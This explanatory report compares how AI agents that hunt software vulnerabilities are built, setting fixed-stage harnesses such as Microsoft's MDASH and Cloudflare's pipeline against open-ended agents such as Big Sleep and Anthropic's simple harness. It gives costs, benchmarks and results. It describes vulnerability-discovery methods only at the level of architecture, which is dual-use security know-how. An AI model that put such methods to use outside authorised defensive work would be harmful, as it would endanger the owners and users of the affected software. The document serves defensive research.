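# How AI Agents That Look for Software Vulnerabilities Are Built: Staged Workflows and Open-Ended Agents

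## What these agents do and how their designs differ

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something its owners never meant to allow, such as reading other people's data or running their own code on the machine. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java library that writes log messages. It let strangers run code on live servers and affected roughly 17,000 Java packages. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have built AI agents that look for such flaws, using two main designs. In a staged workflow, ordinary software divides the search into narrow tasks and gives each one to a separate agent or program. An open-ended agent gets a goal and some tools, and chooses its own steps.

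### Finding a flaw and proving it

A function that copies data without checking its length can look dangerous but does no harm if every route an attacker could take to it checks the length first. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) therefore treat discovery and validation as separate abilities in their review, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). An agent discovers a weakness when it reports a real one without having been pointed to it. It validates a suspicion from any source by confirming or rejecting it and, if it is real, producing evidence, usually a proof of concept, which is an input or test that triggers the flaw.

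A candidate finding is a suspected vulnerability that has not been checked, and a validated finding is one that has passed a check. One system may require a crash as the check, while another may accept a second model's agreement, so a count of validated findings means little unless you know which check was used.

Before agents, people looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by using two kinds of tools, static analysis tools and fuzzers. Static analysis tools reason about code without running it, for example by tracing where data from an attacker could travel. They raise false alarms because they allow for behaviour that the program can't actually show. Fuzzers run the program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watch for crashes. They work best with a crash detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks around memory operations and stops the program with an error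 report when a check fails. OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects since 2016, according to *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). When a fuzzer finds a bug, the input that caused the crash proves that the bug is real. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, think this is a large part of why fuzzing spread further than static analysis.

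Each method misses some kinds of flaw. Many fuzzers favour inputs that reach new code, which doesn't guide them towards flaws that depend on timing. Bajaj and colleagues found such a flaw in the Linux kernel, where two parts of the networking code had to collide within a very short interval. It went undetected from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing and several rounds of review. The kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and few people review it for problems of this sort. Other flaws never cause a crash. If a web application doesn't check whether a user may see a file, it still runs normally, so a crash detector misses the flaw. An agent can read code to work out what it is meant to do, as a reviewer does, and can also run it.

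### The agent loop and the context window

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model working in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps: the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and reasons about the result before choosing the next. An action might be opening a file, running a debugger or searching for every place that calls a function. The model runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that gives it tasks, tools, memory and limits. Nie and colleagues, who reviewed 100 papers, complain that the field uses "agent" inconsistently, sometimes for one model with tools and sometimes for a whole team of planners, executors and critics. It is more useful to think of such a team as several agents inside one harness.

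A model's context window is the most text it can hold at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instructions, source code, tool output and the agent's own earlier reasoning all take up space in it. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) describes a test program of 10,475 lines that took up roughly 113,000 tokens, or about eleven per line. At that rate, the Linux kernel would need more than 300 million tokens.

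Smaller programs can also be a problem, because the context window fills as the agent works. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers systems that mount authorised attacks on computers to test their defences, reports that single agents with tools do well on short jobs but get worse as context accumulates. Bajaj and colleagues ran out of space in the window while examining firmware, the software built into devices, so they created specialist subagents, one for Bluetooth and another for GPS, that could each use their own window for one part of the device.

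One remedy is to divide the work so that no agent needs to see everything. Another is to let a single agent look things up as it needs them. Glazunov and Brand's system, Naptime, has a code browser that fetches one function at a time and shows where else the program uses it. Staged workflows rely heavily on dividing the work and open-ended agents on looking things up, but a builder can use both.

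### Five phases of a search

Bajaj and colleagues (October 2026) divide the search for vulnerabilities into five phases. They used the same outline on the Linux kernel, Apple's XNU kernel, Windows drivers, firmware and web applications.

1. Reconnaissance: learn how the target fits together, where outside input enters it and which open-source libraries it contains.
2. Vulnerability scoping: decide which kinds of flaw are likely and which components deserve attention first.
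3. Hypothesis creation: propose specific candidate findings, from the agent's own reading or with help from fuzzers and static analysis.
4. Hypothesis verification: run an input or script against the target, or have another agent examine the claim. A candidate that fails may be dropped, or go back for more evidence.
5. Downstream applications: report the verified flaw, trace its root cause, patch it, or combine it with other flaws to see how much damage they could do together.

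Their firmware work shows the phases in practice. The agent first read the firmware image and identified the open-source projects it probably contained. It then checked whether known flaws in those projects were still present, which is worthwhile because devices often ship with old copies. Next it studied the projects' source code for new flaws and checked whether the device could actually reach the affected code. One candidate flaw concerned Bluetooth encryption keys that the firmware had left blank. The agent wrongly reported this as a vulnerability, then revised its claim after captured Bluetooth traffic showed that the device was not encrypting its traffic and that its configuration never activated the code with the blank keys. The agent also needed people to help with verification on physical devices, so it asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer and suggested brands and models.

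### Who decides what happens next

Both main designs do this work. They differ in who decides the order.

In a staged workflow, the harness sets the order of tasks, and the model has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes "taskflows", files that list a series of tasks for a language model. The framework runs the tasks in sequence and passes the results of one to the next. An audit starts by dividing the code into components.

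An open-ended agent decides for itself what to do next, as a published log from Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, shows. Google Project Zero (2024) had asked the agent to look at a recent change to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and search for related problems. Its first test failed because the program lacked a module. The agent searched the code for a substitute, built another test around it and eventually crashed the program through a bug slightly different from the one it had been looking for. An agent in a staged workflow can also improvise like this within its task, but it cannot decide to return the whole search to reconnaissance.

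Designs between the two ends can be ordered roughly by how much the harness fixes before the search begins. A single agent with tools is at the open end. Parallel independent agents are slightly more structured. Several copies attack the same target without communicating, and the harness collects what they find. Glazunov and Brand recommend separate attempts because they found that models were inefficient at pursuing several hypotheses within one attempt. David and Gervais tested this kind of arrangement with three agents that worked alone, and the harness kept the best result. They also tried a version with slightly more contact between agents, in which each agent voted on which flaw was most likely.

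In a swarm, the agents share messages and divide the work among themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same prompt. They coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. Anthropic compared the swarm with its usual practice of running agents in parallel.

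In a planner-with-specialists design, one agent directs the others. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) uses an orchestrator that first directs analysis and critique agents to find candidate vulnerabilities, then a second group to reproduce them in an isolated environment. This design depends heavily on the planner's judgement. In the central-planner version that David and Gervais tested, the planner ranked its suspicions and the system tried only the first, so the run failed if that choice was bad. The fixed pipeline, such as GitHub's taskflows, is at the far end of the range because a person wrote the sequence of steps beforehand.

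Most real systems fall somewhere between staged workflows and open-ended agents. Even Anthropic's swarm has a fixed final stage, the arbiter. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, mixes the two designs more thoroughly, as Baxevanis (2026) describes in *The triage is the product*. Many agents work on one target without a central process assigning jobs, and each records what it is working on in a shared repository that the others can see. The work is still divided into definite roles: reconnaissance, hunting, filling gaps in coverage and validation. Baxevanis says that Cloudflare's staged system helped shape these roles, but advises against giving agents numbered procedures, because they keep following the steps after these have stopped making sense.

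### Counting hits and misses

A small invented example is enough to define the few measures needed to compare designs. Suppose a program contains 10 real flaws. An agent produces 20 candidate findings, of which 8 are real. A validator, the agent or program that tries to confirm or disprove each candidate, passes 9 of the 20, and 6 of those 9 are real.

The system reported 3 false positives, meaning vulnerabilities that do not exist. Its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is 6 out of 9, or 67%. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The agent missed 2 of the flaws, and the validator wrongly dismissed 2 that the agent had found, which are called false rejections. Without the validator, recall would have been 80%, but precision only 40%.

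False rejections are easy to overlook because nobody sees the discarded findings. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in 2025, one flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, found that systems that ran each input only once discarded valid proofs.

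Recall cannot be measured in real software because nobody knows how many flaws a system missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems on precision, since anyone can check the findings a system reports. Measuring recall requires tests in which the organisers already know the flaws.

Wang and colleagues' CyberGym benchmark contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. By default, the agent receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, often including its type and approximate location. It must then produce an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. The usual score therefore measures how well an agent proves the existence of a flaw that someone else has found, and it covers only memory errors that a crash detector can catch. A harder setting withholds the description. A successor with 920 tasks, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), requires agents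 to find flaws, prove them and write the patches.

### Early history, 2023 to 2025

The models in these early systems are long out of date, but the designs are still in use. *PentestGPT* (2023) split authorised attacks on computers among three modules, each with its own model session. One kept track of the overall state, another wrote commands and the third condensed tool output. This design was meant to stop the model from forgetting what it had already tried. It did better than a plain model on 13 practice machines, but still lost context in long sessions, according to *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026). *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) put a planning agent in charge of subagents and tested the team on 14 real vulnerabilities that it had not seen described. The team performed up to 4.3 times better than earlier agent frameworks.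 Naptime, which appeared the same month, instead used one agent with good tools. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 on a set of buffer overflow tests in the original benchmark paper. With Naptime it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten attempts. That autumn Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw, which Project Zero believed to be the first public case of an agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. A fuzzer failed to rediscover the flaw in 150 hours of processor time, but the Big Sleep team still thought a fuzzer made specially for the target would probably do at least as well as the agent.

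The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested both designs on a much larger scale. Seven finalists, chosen from 42 entrants, built systems that worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of them and patched 43. The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

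The finalists covered most of the range of designs. Buttercup, from the security firm Trail of Bits, used fixed workflows and turned to language models only where older tools fell short. RoboDuck, from the firm Theori, gave its agents as much autonomy as possible. Atlantis, the winner, ran many independent methods side by side. The systems still relied heavily on older techniques such as fuzzing. When Zhang and colleagues later ran parallel fuzzing by itself under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. But six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed, which the researchers credit largely to language models.

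Buttercup finished second with 219.4 points and RoboDuck third with 210.7, but this order is weak evidence that Buttercup's method was better. RoboDuck was ahead until the judges deducted points for inaccurate submissions. Both systems also stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large project filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability, and conclude that a low score could mean either a weak method or a system that crashed.

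## The case for dividing the work into fixed stages

Several members of the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge later joined Microsoft, where their new group built MDASH, a staged workflow that searches the company's own code for vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, which announced the system in May 2026, gives as its main lesson that the harness produces the results and the model is one input.

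Other builders also credit the system around the model. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, calls the harness "the bit that lasts" while models come and go. Lair (2026) makes the same point in *From AI Agents to RCE*, which describes a workflow at the French security firm Quarkslab. A researcher outside these companies makes a similar case in *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. The researcher reports using commercial models and an open-source framework called IronCurtain to replicate the kind of discovery that Anthropic had presented as the work of its restricted Mythos Preview.

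Supporters of fixed stages argue, roughly, that searching a large program takes hundreds of small investigations, many of which a model can do well. They say it is much worse at tracking which ones it has done or skipped, and at checking its own conclusions. Ordinary software can do the tracking, and a separate agent can do the checking. The software also stays in use when a better model replaces the current one, which now happens every few months.

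But an open-ended agent has a harness too. Naptime's big gain on the buffer overflow tests came from giving one agent better tools, without dividing the search into stages. So evidence that the harness matters supports fixed stages only if the benefit comes from dividing the work.

### How MDASH divides a search

Microsoft gives several reasons why its own code is hard to audit. Windows and its drivers are private, so models have not seen the code in training and can't rely on familiar patterns. An engineer also has to deal with each finding, so false alarms waste engineers' time. MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents in five stages, so that engineers see only findings that have passed several kinds of checks.

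In the prepare stage, the harness reads the source code and builds indexes that agents can search. It also analyzes past changes to the code and produces a threat model, which describes who might attack the program, where they could reach it and what they might try. In the scan stage, agents that Microsoft calls auditors examine particular paths through the code. With each candidate finding, they submit a hypothesis about what goes wrong and the evidence for it.

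In the validation stage, a different group of agents, the debaters, argues for and against each candidate, focusing on whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. The harness then merges candidates that describe the same flaw, such as those that a single patch would fix. In the prove stage, agents write and run an input that should trigger the flaw. For C and C++ code, AddressSanitizer can confirm the memory error. Some kinds of flaw are not suited to this kind of proof, so MDASH attempts it only where it makes sense.

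Each stage has its own instructions, tools and stopping rule, because Microsoft doesn't expect one agent to spot, check and prove a flaw in a single pass. Microsoft doesn't list the stopping rules, but one rule wouldn't suit every stage. A prover can stop when the program crashes, while an auditor gets no such signal when it has found everything and needs some other rule for ending its search. The stages also need different standards of evidence. An auditor should raise suspicions that it can't yet prove, but a debater that accepted claims on so little evidence would let nearly everything through.

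MDASH also uses several models. One of the strongest available does the heavy reasoning, and distilled models, which are smaller, cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones, do much of the debating. A second strong model gives an independent opinion. Microsoft treats disagreement between models as a signal. If an auditor flags something and a debater can't refute it, Microsoft considers the finding more credible.

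A debate between models works only if they make different mistakes. Cloudflare has some evidence that they do, since different models pointed at the same target each found a different share of the bugs. PentesterLab (2026), which comments on security research, draws on Anthropic's work on groups of agents to warn that copies of the same model agree too easily and can repeat one mistake at scale. So a debate between two copies may add less than it seems to.

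Stages also give human experts a place to add what they know. For example, many suspected flaws in the Common Log File System, a Windows logging component, look interesting until someone tries to build a log file that triggers them. Microsoft wrote a plugin for the prove stage that encodes enough of the file format to build one, so the model doesn't have to work this out each time. When a new model comes out, engineers can try it in one stage and compare the results while the plugins and everything else stay the same. Microsoft considers this the most important property of the design over time.

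### Microsoft's tests

The first test used StorageDrive, a sample device driver that Microsoft uses in interviews for security research jobs. It contains 21 deliberate flaws, including memory errors, missing input checks and locking mistakes. Microsoft has never published the driver, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 flaws with its default settings and reported no false positives.

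This is a strong result for a small test. Microsoft reports no false positives only for "this run", and a single run can't show how much the results vary. The flaws were also planted for a job candidate to find, and an interview exercise is limited evidence for Microsoft's conclusion that MDASH can approximate professional researchers.

The second test was closer to real work. Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of two heavily reviewed Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that Microsoft's security team had confirmed over five years. MDASH found 27 of 28 past cases (96%) in the log component and all 7 in the component that handles internet traffic. Microsoft partly credits the log plugin for the 96%.

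Microsoft points out that these figures come from a limited number of past cases in its own code and don't predict how many of the next flaws MDASH will find. The set of seven is especially small. A system that finds only two-thirds of such flaws would still find all seven about once in 17 tries. Microsoft also designed the specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, so some of the test cases may have shaped the agents that later found them. The models may also have read public accounts of the old flaws. The interview driver avoids this last problem, but its flaws are artificial.

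Microsoft puts more weight on new discoveries. Its May announcement listed 16 vulnerabilities that its engineers found with MDASH in Windows networking and authentication code. Four were critical, ten were in the kernel, and an attacker could reach most of the 16 over a network without a password. One critical flaw involved six source files, none of which looked wrong when read alone. The best evidence that it was a flaw came from another place in the same code, where the programmers handled the same situation correctly.

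Microsoft argues that a system built around a single model tends to miss flaws like this because finding them requires comparing distant pieces of code. The argument is plausible, but Microsoft supports it by reasoning about the code and doesn't report running a single agent on the same files. An open-ended agent with a good search tool can also compare files. MDASH has found serious flaws in code that experts have reviewed for years, but it's unclear from these discoveries how much the stages contributed.

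### Why Cloudflare outgrew a single session

Cloudflare's account is more useful on this point because its engineers started with a simpler design and explain what went wrong with it. Their first version was a skill, a file of about 450 lines of instructions that a coding agent followed in one session on one repository (the stored code for a project).

The skill already had seven phases. Three research agents described how the code fitted together, and then one hunter for each type of attack tried to break it. Validators tried to disprove the findings. Findings that survived went into a written report and a structured file, whose format a program checked. A fresh agent then compared every finding with the source code again, and the last phase submitted those that passed. Cloudflare later turned these phases, almost one for one, into the separate stages of its harness. The main change was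 that ordinary software now keeps track of the work, which the session had to do in the skill.

The skill found real bugs, but a single run found only about half of those that several runs found together, and they tended to be the simpler ones. Cloudflare makes no claim about what share of all the existing bugs the skill found. Its engineers could have run the skill ten times and compared the results by hand, but they took the need to do so as a sign that it was time for a proper harness.

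They ran into three limits.

After about an hour, the agent's context window filled up. The agent then had to compress its earlier work, and it forgot bugs it had already found. AppSec Adventures' *Project Glasswing* (2026), summarizing an earlier Cloudflare post, reports that one agent covers less than 0.1% of a codebase before this happens. A larger window would help only to a limited extent. Tellier and Vincent, two testers at the security firm Synacktiv, estimate in their talk *The Augmented Auditor* (2026) that a million tokens hold about 3.5 megabytes of code.

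Code that fits in a model's context window may still be too long for the model to analyze reliably. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, guidance from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, warns that models attend less reliably to details in a long input. If a program accepts dangerous data on line 10 and makes it safe on line 500, a model may lose track of the second step and report a flaw that isn't there. But Czarniak also warns that cutting code into pieces can hide the path that data takes between them. This is less of a problem when each agent gets one question and can fetch the relevant code than when the code itself is split among agents.

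Cloudflare now keeps findings and progress in a database outside the model. Each agent gets a job small enough to use less than a quarter of its context window.

A crash in the middle of a session meant starting again, and a full scan of a complex repository takes hours. Cloudflare's longest run took just over 14 hours. Every stage in the harness saves its results as it goes, so a crash loses only the task in progress. The harness may also record a failed task as a clean one, because an error from the model's provider can arrive as ordinary text. The harness therefore checks the text of responses. It also treats a hunter that finds nothing as a possible failure and runs the task again.

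**Connections between repositories.** A session limited to one repository has no information about the applications that use its code. A library may be safe as long as every program that calls it checks the input first, and the flaw appears when one program skips the check. Cloudflare says that a surprising number of bugs show up where components meet.

Cloudflare thinks that letting one agent start subagents, as Bajaj and colleagues did for firmware, is a good way to begin. Its own searches involve hundreds of investigations, and the harness has to keep their results from one run to the next, remove duplicates, and follow the results across repositories. Cloudflare doesn't believe that better instructions to a single agent can do this.

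### Cloudflare's eight stages

It took about six weeks to get from the first run of the skill to a harness that could scan 128 repositories. The harness has eight stages:

1. Recon: three agents map the repository and its likely threats. They can add types of attack that are specific to the code to about ten built-in types.
2. Hunt: each agent looks for one type of attack. It can compile and run pieces of the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm.
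3. Validate: ordinary code checks the finding's basic facts, such as whether the files it cites exist. A separate agent then tries to disprove it.
4. Gap-filling: an agent creates new hunting tasks for parts of the code that have had little attention.
5. Deduplication: code and agents group together findings that have the same root cause.
6. Tracing: an agent looks for other repositories that depend on the flawed code and creates hunting tasks there.
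7. Feedback: an agent looks at failed validations, shallow searches and repeated misses, then rewrites the instructions for tasks still waiting in the queue.
8. Report: a script writes up the results without using a model.

The stages in the list from gap-filling onwards run in a loop while the hunt continues, so a flaw found late can still lead to new searches elsewhere. The findings then go to a second system, which uses a different model to judge whether each flaw matters in practice and to draft a fix for a person to approve.

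The best argument for having software direct the work is that it can find and fill gaps in coverage. The harness treats each repository as a grid, with areas of code along one side and types of attack along the other. If no agent has looked for memory errors in the code that reads network messages, the harness creates a task for that square. An open-ended agent may examine the same square or spend the whole session on something else, and you would have to read its log to find out. The grid also helps Cloudflare test changes. When its engineers alter an agent's instructions, they run the new version on a repository reserved for testing and check whether coverage improves.

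Coverage is only a proxy for recall, because an agent can examine an area and still miss the flaw in it. Cloudflare acknowledges this and tracks whether repeated runs of its harness keep finding new bugs. They do, which means the harness still misses some flaws.

Narrow tasks may improve the quality of the model's reasoning as well as its coverage. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026), summarizing an earlier Cloudflare post, reports that the model reasons better about whether code contains a bug and whether an outsider can reach it when asked these questions separately. If a function copies data without checking its length, the model can find the bug by reading only that function, but it has to examine every route into the function to tell whether an outsider can reach it. An agent that tries to answer both questions at once may dismiss a real bug because the route is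 hard to find, or report a harmless one because the code looks so bad.

Cloudflare suggests that other teams start with three of its eight stages (recon, hunting and validation), a database to hold the results, and a validator that can't submit findings of its own. A team with only one important repository doesn't need tracing. Cloudflare advises adding a stage only when the lack of it is slowing the work down. This claim is more modest than Microsoft's and easier to accept, because each addition addresses a problem that the engineers had already met.

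### What Google, Mandiant and Quarkslab leave to the agent

Google has published two staged designs. One, Mantis, comes from its cloud security teams, which use a fuller version internally and have released the core as open source. The other, the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, comes from Mandiant, which uses it on clients' code. Both start by building a map, as Quarkslab's workflow does, but the maps differ in kind.

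Mantis summarises each file, then each directory, then the whole repository. A strategist agent reads the summaries and decides which parts to investigate, and research agents open the actual code only for those parts. Betz and Shah (2026) say in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that this cuts token use by more than 85%. However, a summary may leave out the detail that would have raised suspicion, in which case the strategist may not assign a research agent to read that code.

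Mandiant's agents read more of the code at the start. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes explorer agents that study areas such as logins, permissions and routing, then combine their notes into a threat model. A consultant must approve the threat model before the search continues, since a mistake in it would affect every later stage. A small, cheap model then checks every file in scope and lists the places where outside input enters the program. For each place worth pursuing, another agent gathers the relevant code from elsewhere, such as permission checks and filters. This is one way to address Czarniak's worry about cutting code into pieces, because the agent brings together the pieces needed to answer a single question.

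Quarkslab relies more on conventional analysis. Its harness represents the program as a graph that agents can query, and analyses it with ordinary rule-based software. The agents interpret the output, propose ways to attack the program, and follow the code involved. The work has five steps: mapping, analysis, checking candidates with a proof of concept, combining flaws, and exploitation.

The three differ more in how much they leave open after that. Mandiant finishes each phase before starting the next, but gives agents plenty of freedom within the phase that generates hypotheses. One agent looks for missing or faulty access controls, and another follows data from the user towards dangerous operations. Neither does much to check its own hypotheses, because Mandiant wants as many as possible. The consultant sets a filter that limits how many go forward, and other agents check those later,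 so the first two can often be wrong without much harm.

The public version of Mantis, Google's *Mantis Skills*, is looser. It contains 16 skills, from studying the project's history to writing the final report, and a person can run them one at a time. Google calls the set a starting point to adapt and intends it for demonstration only. In Quarkslab's workflow, the stages are mainly places where a person can step in. A researcher checks every step that matters and decides which leads deserve more time. Lair's reason is that if a tool makes every decision itself, the researcher can't trust its conclusion without redoing the work.

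Stages also let a firm reuse its experience. PentesterLab notes that Mandiant's sequence closely follows the way people review code. Mandiant's consultants have written rules for different languages, frameworks and types of vulnerability. Agents use the language and framework rules throughout, but they use the vulnerability rules only towards the end, when they have to find, confirm and rate vulnerabilities. Mandiant added these rules because human reviewers could catch false positives in the findings but not flaws that the agents had missed.

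The evidence for these three systems is thinner than the descriptions of them. Mandiant says its harness found more than 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days, in code that attackers had stolen from a company. It also tests each major release on specially written programs with known flaws, but gives no scores. Betz and Shah say fewer than 7% of findings from "naive" AI scanning are real, but they don't explain what those scanners did or give the equivalent figure for Mantis. Quarkslab found two flaws in FreeRDP, a program for controlling another computer remotely, that an attacker could combine to run code on a user's machine. That is a serious result, but it comes from one target, and an expert guided the search.

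All of these builders have a stake in the outcome. Microsoft uses MDASH on its own products and is testing it with customers. Google recommends its commercial security products alongside Mandiant's harness, and Quarkslab is a security company showing what its researchers can do. Cloudflare also sells security services, although its account reads more like a user's notes and includes several things that didn't work. Their experience is good evidence about the problems that arise in running these searches at scale, but weaker evidence that fixed stages beat a capable agent with the same budget. A company that has spent months on a harness has little reason to publish a test in which the harness made no difference.

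### Leads that fall outside the plan

Good researchers often find something other than what they were looking for, as Big Sleep did in SQLite. An agent with a narrow assignment may have no good way to pursue something odd it notices elsewhere in the program. It would have to neglect its task to follow the lead, and if it doesn't, the lead may be lost when its session ends. Baxevanis advises against numbered procedures for a similar reason.

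Cloudflare handles this by turning the lead into a new task. A hunter that finds something outside its scope can start a sibling agent with a precise description of what to examine, then return to its own work. About 9% of all tasks begin this way, but the share ranges from almost none to about a fifth depending on the model, so the option is of little use with some models. The sibling also starts from a description, so a suspicion too vague for the first agent to put into words may be lost.

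When a hunter or validator needs a tool or test environment that it doesn't have, it can add a request to a shared wishlist, and the harness runs the task again once someone has supplied what was missing. One agent asked for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system so that it could confirm a flaw from start to finish. By June 2026, agents had written to the wishlist 25,472 times across 128 repositories, and it was the most used tool in the system. This suggests that the engineers had not anticipated much of what the agents would need.

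Cloudflare also connected Semgrep, a static analysis tool, to the whole system, but the hunter agents never used it in a month of runs. They read the code and ran it instead. Quality improved most when Cloudflare gave the hunters a sandbox where they could build and crash programs. Its engineers now advise others to watch which tools agents choose before building in more. Although Cloudflare strongly favours stages, its experience is an argument against planning too much in advance.

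Tellier and Vincent of Synacktiv made the opposite choice to Cloudflare's and put static analysis at the centre of their method. CodeQL, a tool that turns source code into a database, narrows the program down to suspicious paths, and the model reads only those. They find that an agent without clear instructions "goes in every direction". They want to keep clients' code on their own systems, so they prefer models they can run themselves, and they closely watch the cost of each vulnerability found. Cloudflare, by contrast, uses whichever leading model currently suits the job. A weaker model may need more direction, which would explain why both firms are happy with opposite choices, but neither has tested this.

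The kind of flaw may matter too. In a logic bug, a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, often without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find these bugs and found that the simplest methods worked best.

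## The case for giving an agent a goal and few instructions

If extra structure helps anywhere, it should help with logic bugs, because they rarely cause a crash that would show the agent it has found one. Nicholas Carlini, one of the four people who ran Anthropic's comparison, has argued for much of 2026 that a capable model needs very little extra structure.

The first large result in favour of this view came in February 2026, when Carlini, Lucas and colleagues published their work with Claude Opus 4.6 on the day Anthropic released it. They put the model in a virtual machine with the source code of open-source projects and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers. They didn't explain how to use the tools or build a special harness for finding vulnerabilities. By the time they published, they had found and confirmed more than 500 high-severity flaws. Some had gone undetected for decades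 in projects that fuzzers had tested for years.

### Anthropic's simple harness

Two months later, the same group tested a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and published its method in more detail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does very little.

The system puts the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. There it runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to look for a security flaw. The agent reads the code, identifies a possible flaw and runs the program to check whether the flaw is real. It can use a debugger or add debugging code, and it can repeat the process as often as it chooses. Its final output is either a statement that it found no flaw or a report with a proof of concept and the steps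 to reproduce the flaw.

Before the agents start, the harness has the model rank every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. The harness then asks each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. When an agent reports a flaw, a new agent judges whether it is real and interesting. This filters out flaws that exist but would affect almost nobody.

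The ranking saves money, since searching a file of constants costs something and finds nothing. Assigning different files adds variety. Carlini explains in an interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), that a model does roughly the same thing each time it gets the same request. A hundred identical runs would therefore keep finding the same flaws. Naming a different file in each request points each agent to a different part of the program. The agent doesn't have to stay in that file, or even read it, and it sometimes finds a flaw somewhere else. Cloudflare's harness makes similar assignments for a different purpose, which is to have each agent search the area it is given.

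### What the searches found and cost

The group ran this harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that handles TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. The flaw would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP.

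Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on, cost roughly $10,000. They found a 16-year-old flaw in the code that decodes H.264, a common video format, along with several others. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the old flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit. Finding it is impressive mainly because researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and have even written papers on how to do it.

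The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody could tell beforehand which run would succeed, so finding the flaw also meant paying for the unsuccessful runs. A fairer measure is the cost of all the runs divided by the number of findings. If "several dozen" findings means about 40, that comes to at most $500 each, not counting the time people spent checking them.

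Luck also affects the cost, because finding a flaw can take many attempts. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that in the earlier work with Opus 4.6, the team made about 20 attempts at each entry point, a place where outside data enters a program, and at some only 2 of the 20 found a flaw. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, a team needs seven attempts for better than even odds and 22 for a 90% chance. A team that tries a simple harness once and finds nothing has therefore learned very little about whether the program is safe.

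Cheap searches also leave people with more results to check. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reported that Carlini had identified five vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and had hundreds of potential crashes that a person still had to check.

### Why fewer instructions might work better

An open-ended agent can change its approach in response to what it finds. In the February work, an agent looking for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, tried fuzzing and then read the code by hand, without much success. It then turned to the project's change history, found a change that fixed a security problem, and searched for other places that used the same function. One of those places lacked the fix, and the agent built a file that crashed the program. A staged workflow can also include a step for studying old fixes, as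 MDASH does, but its designer has to think of that step in advance.

PentesterLab (2026) describes a similar change of plan in a search of zlib, a widely used compression library. The model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, concluded that reading such heavily reviewed code again was unlikely to be productive. Instead, it set up a fuzzing campaign with tests for about a dozen entry points and had it running within a day. When one test caused a crash, the model worked out that the crash required a state that a real program would probably never reach.

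Another advantage is that nobody has to predict what kind of flaw the agent will find. Carlini gave the same general request for each of several content management systems, the software that runs many websites, without describing any type of attack. In one of them, Ghost, the agent found a way for a stranger to manipulate database queries and take over the site as an administrator. According to Carlini, the project's security records had never listed a critical flaw. Cloudflare's system, by contrast, uses a built-in list of attack types to direct much of its search.

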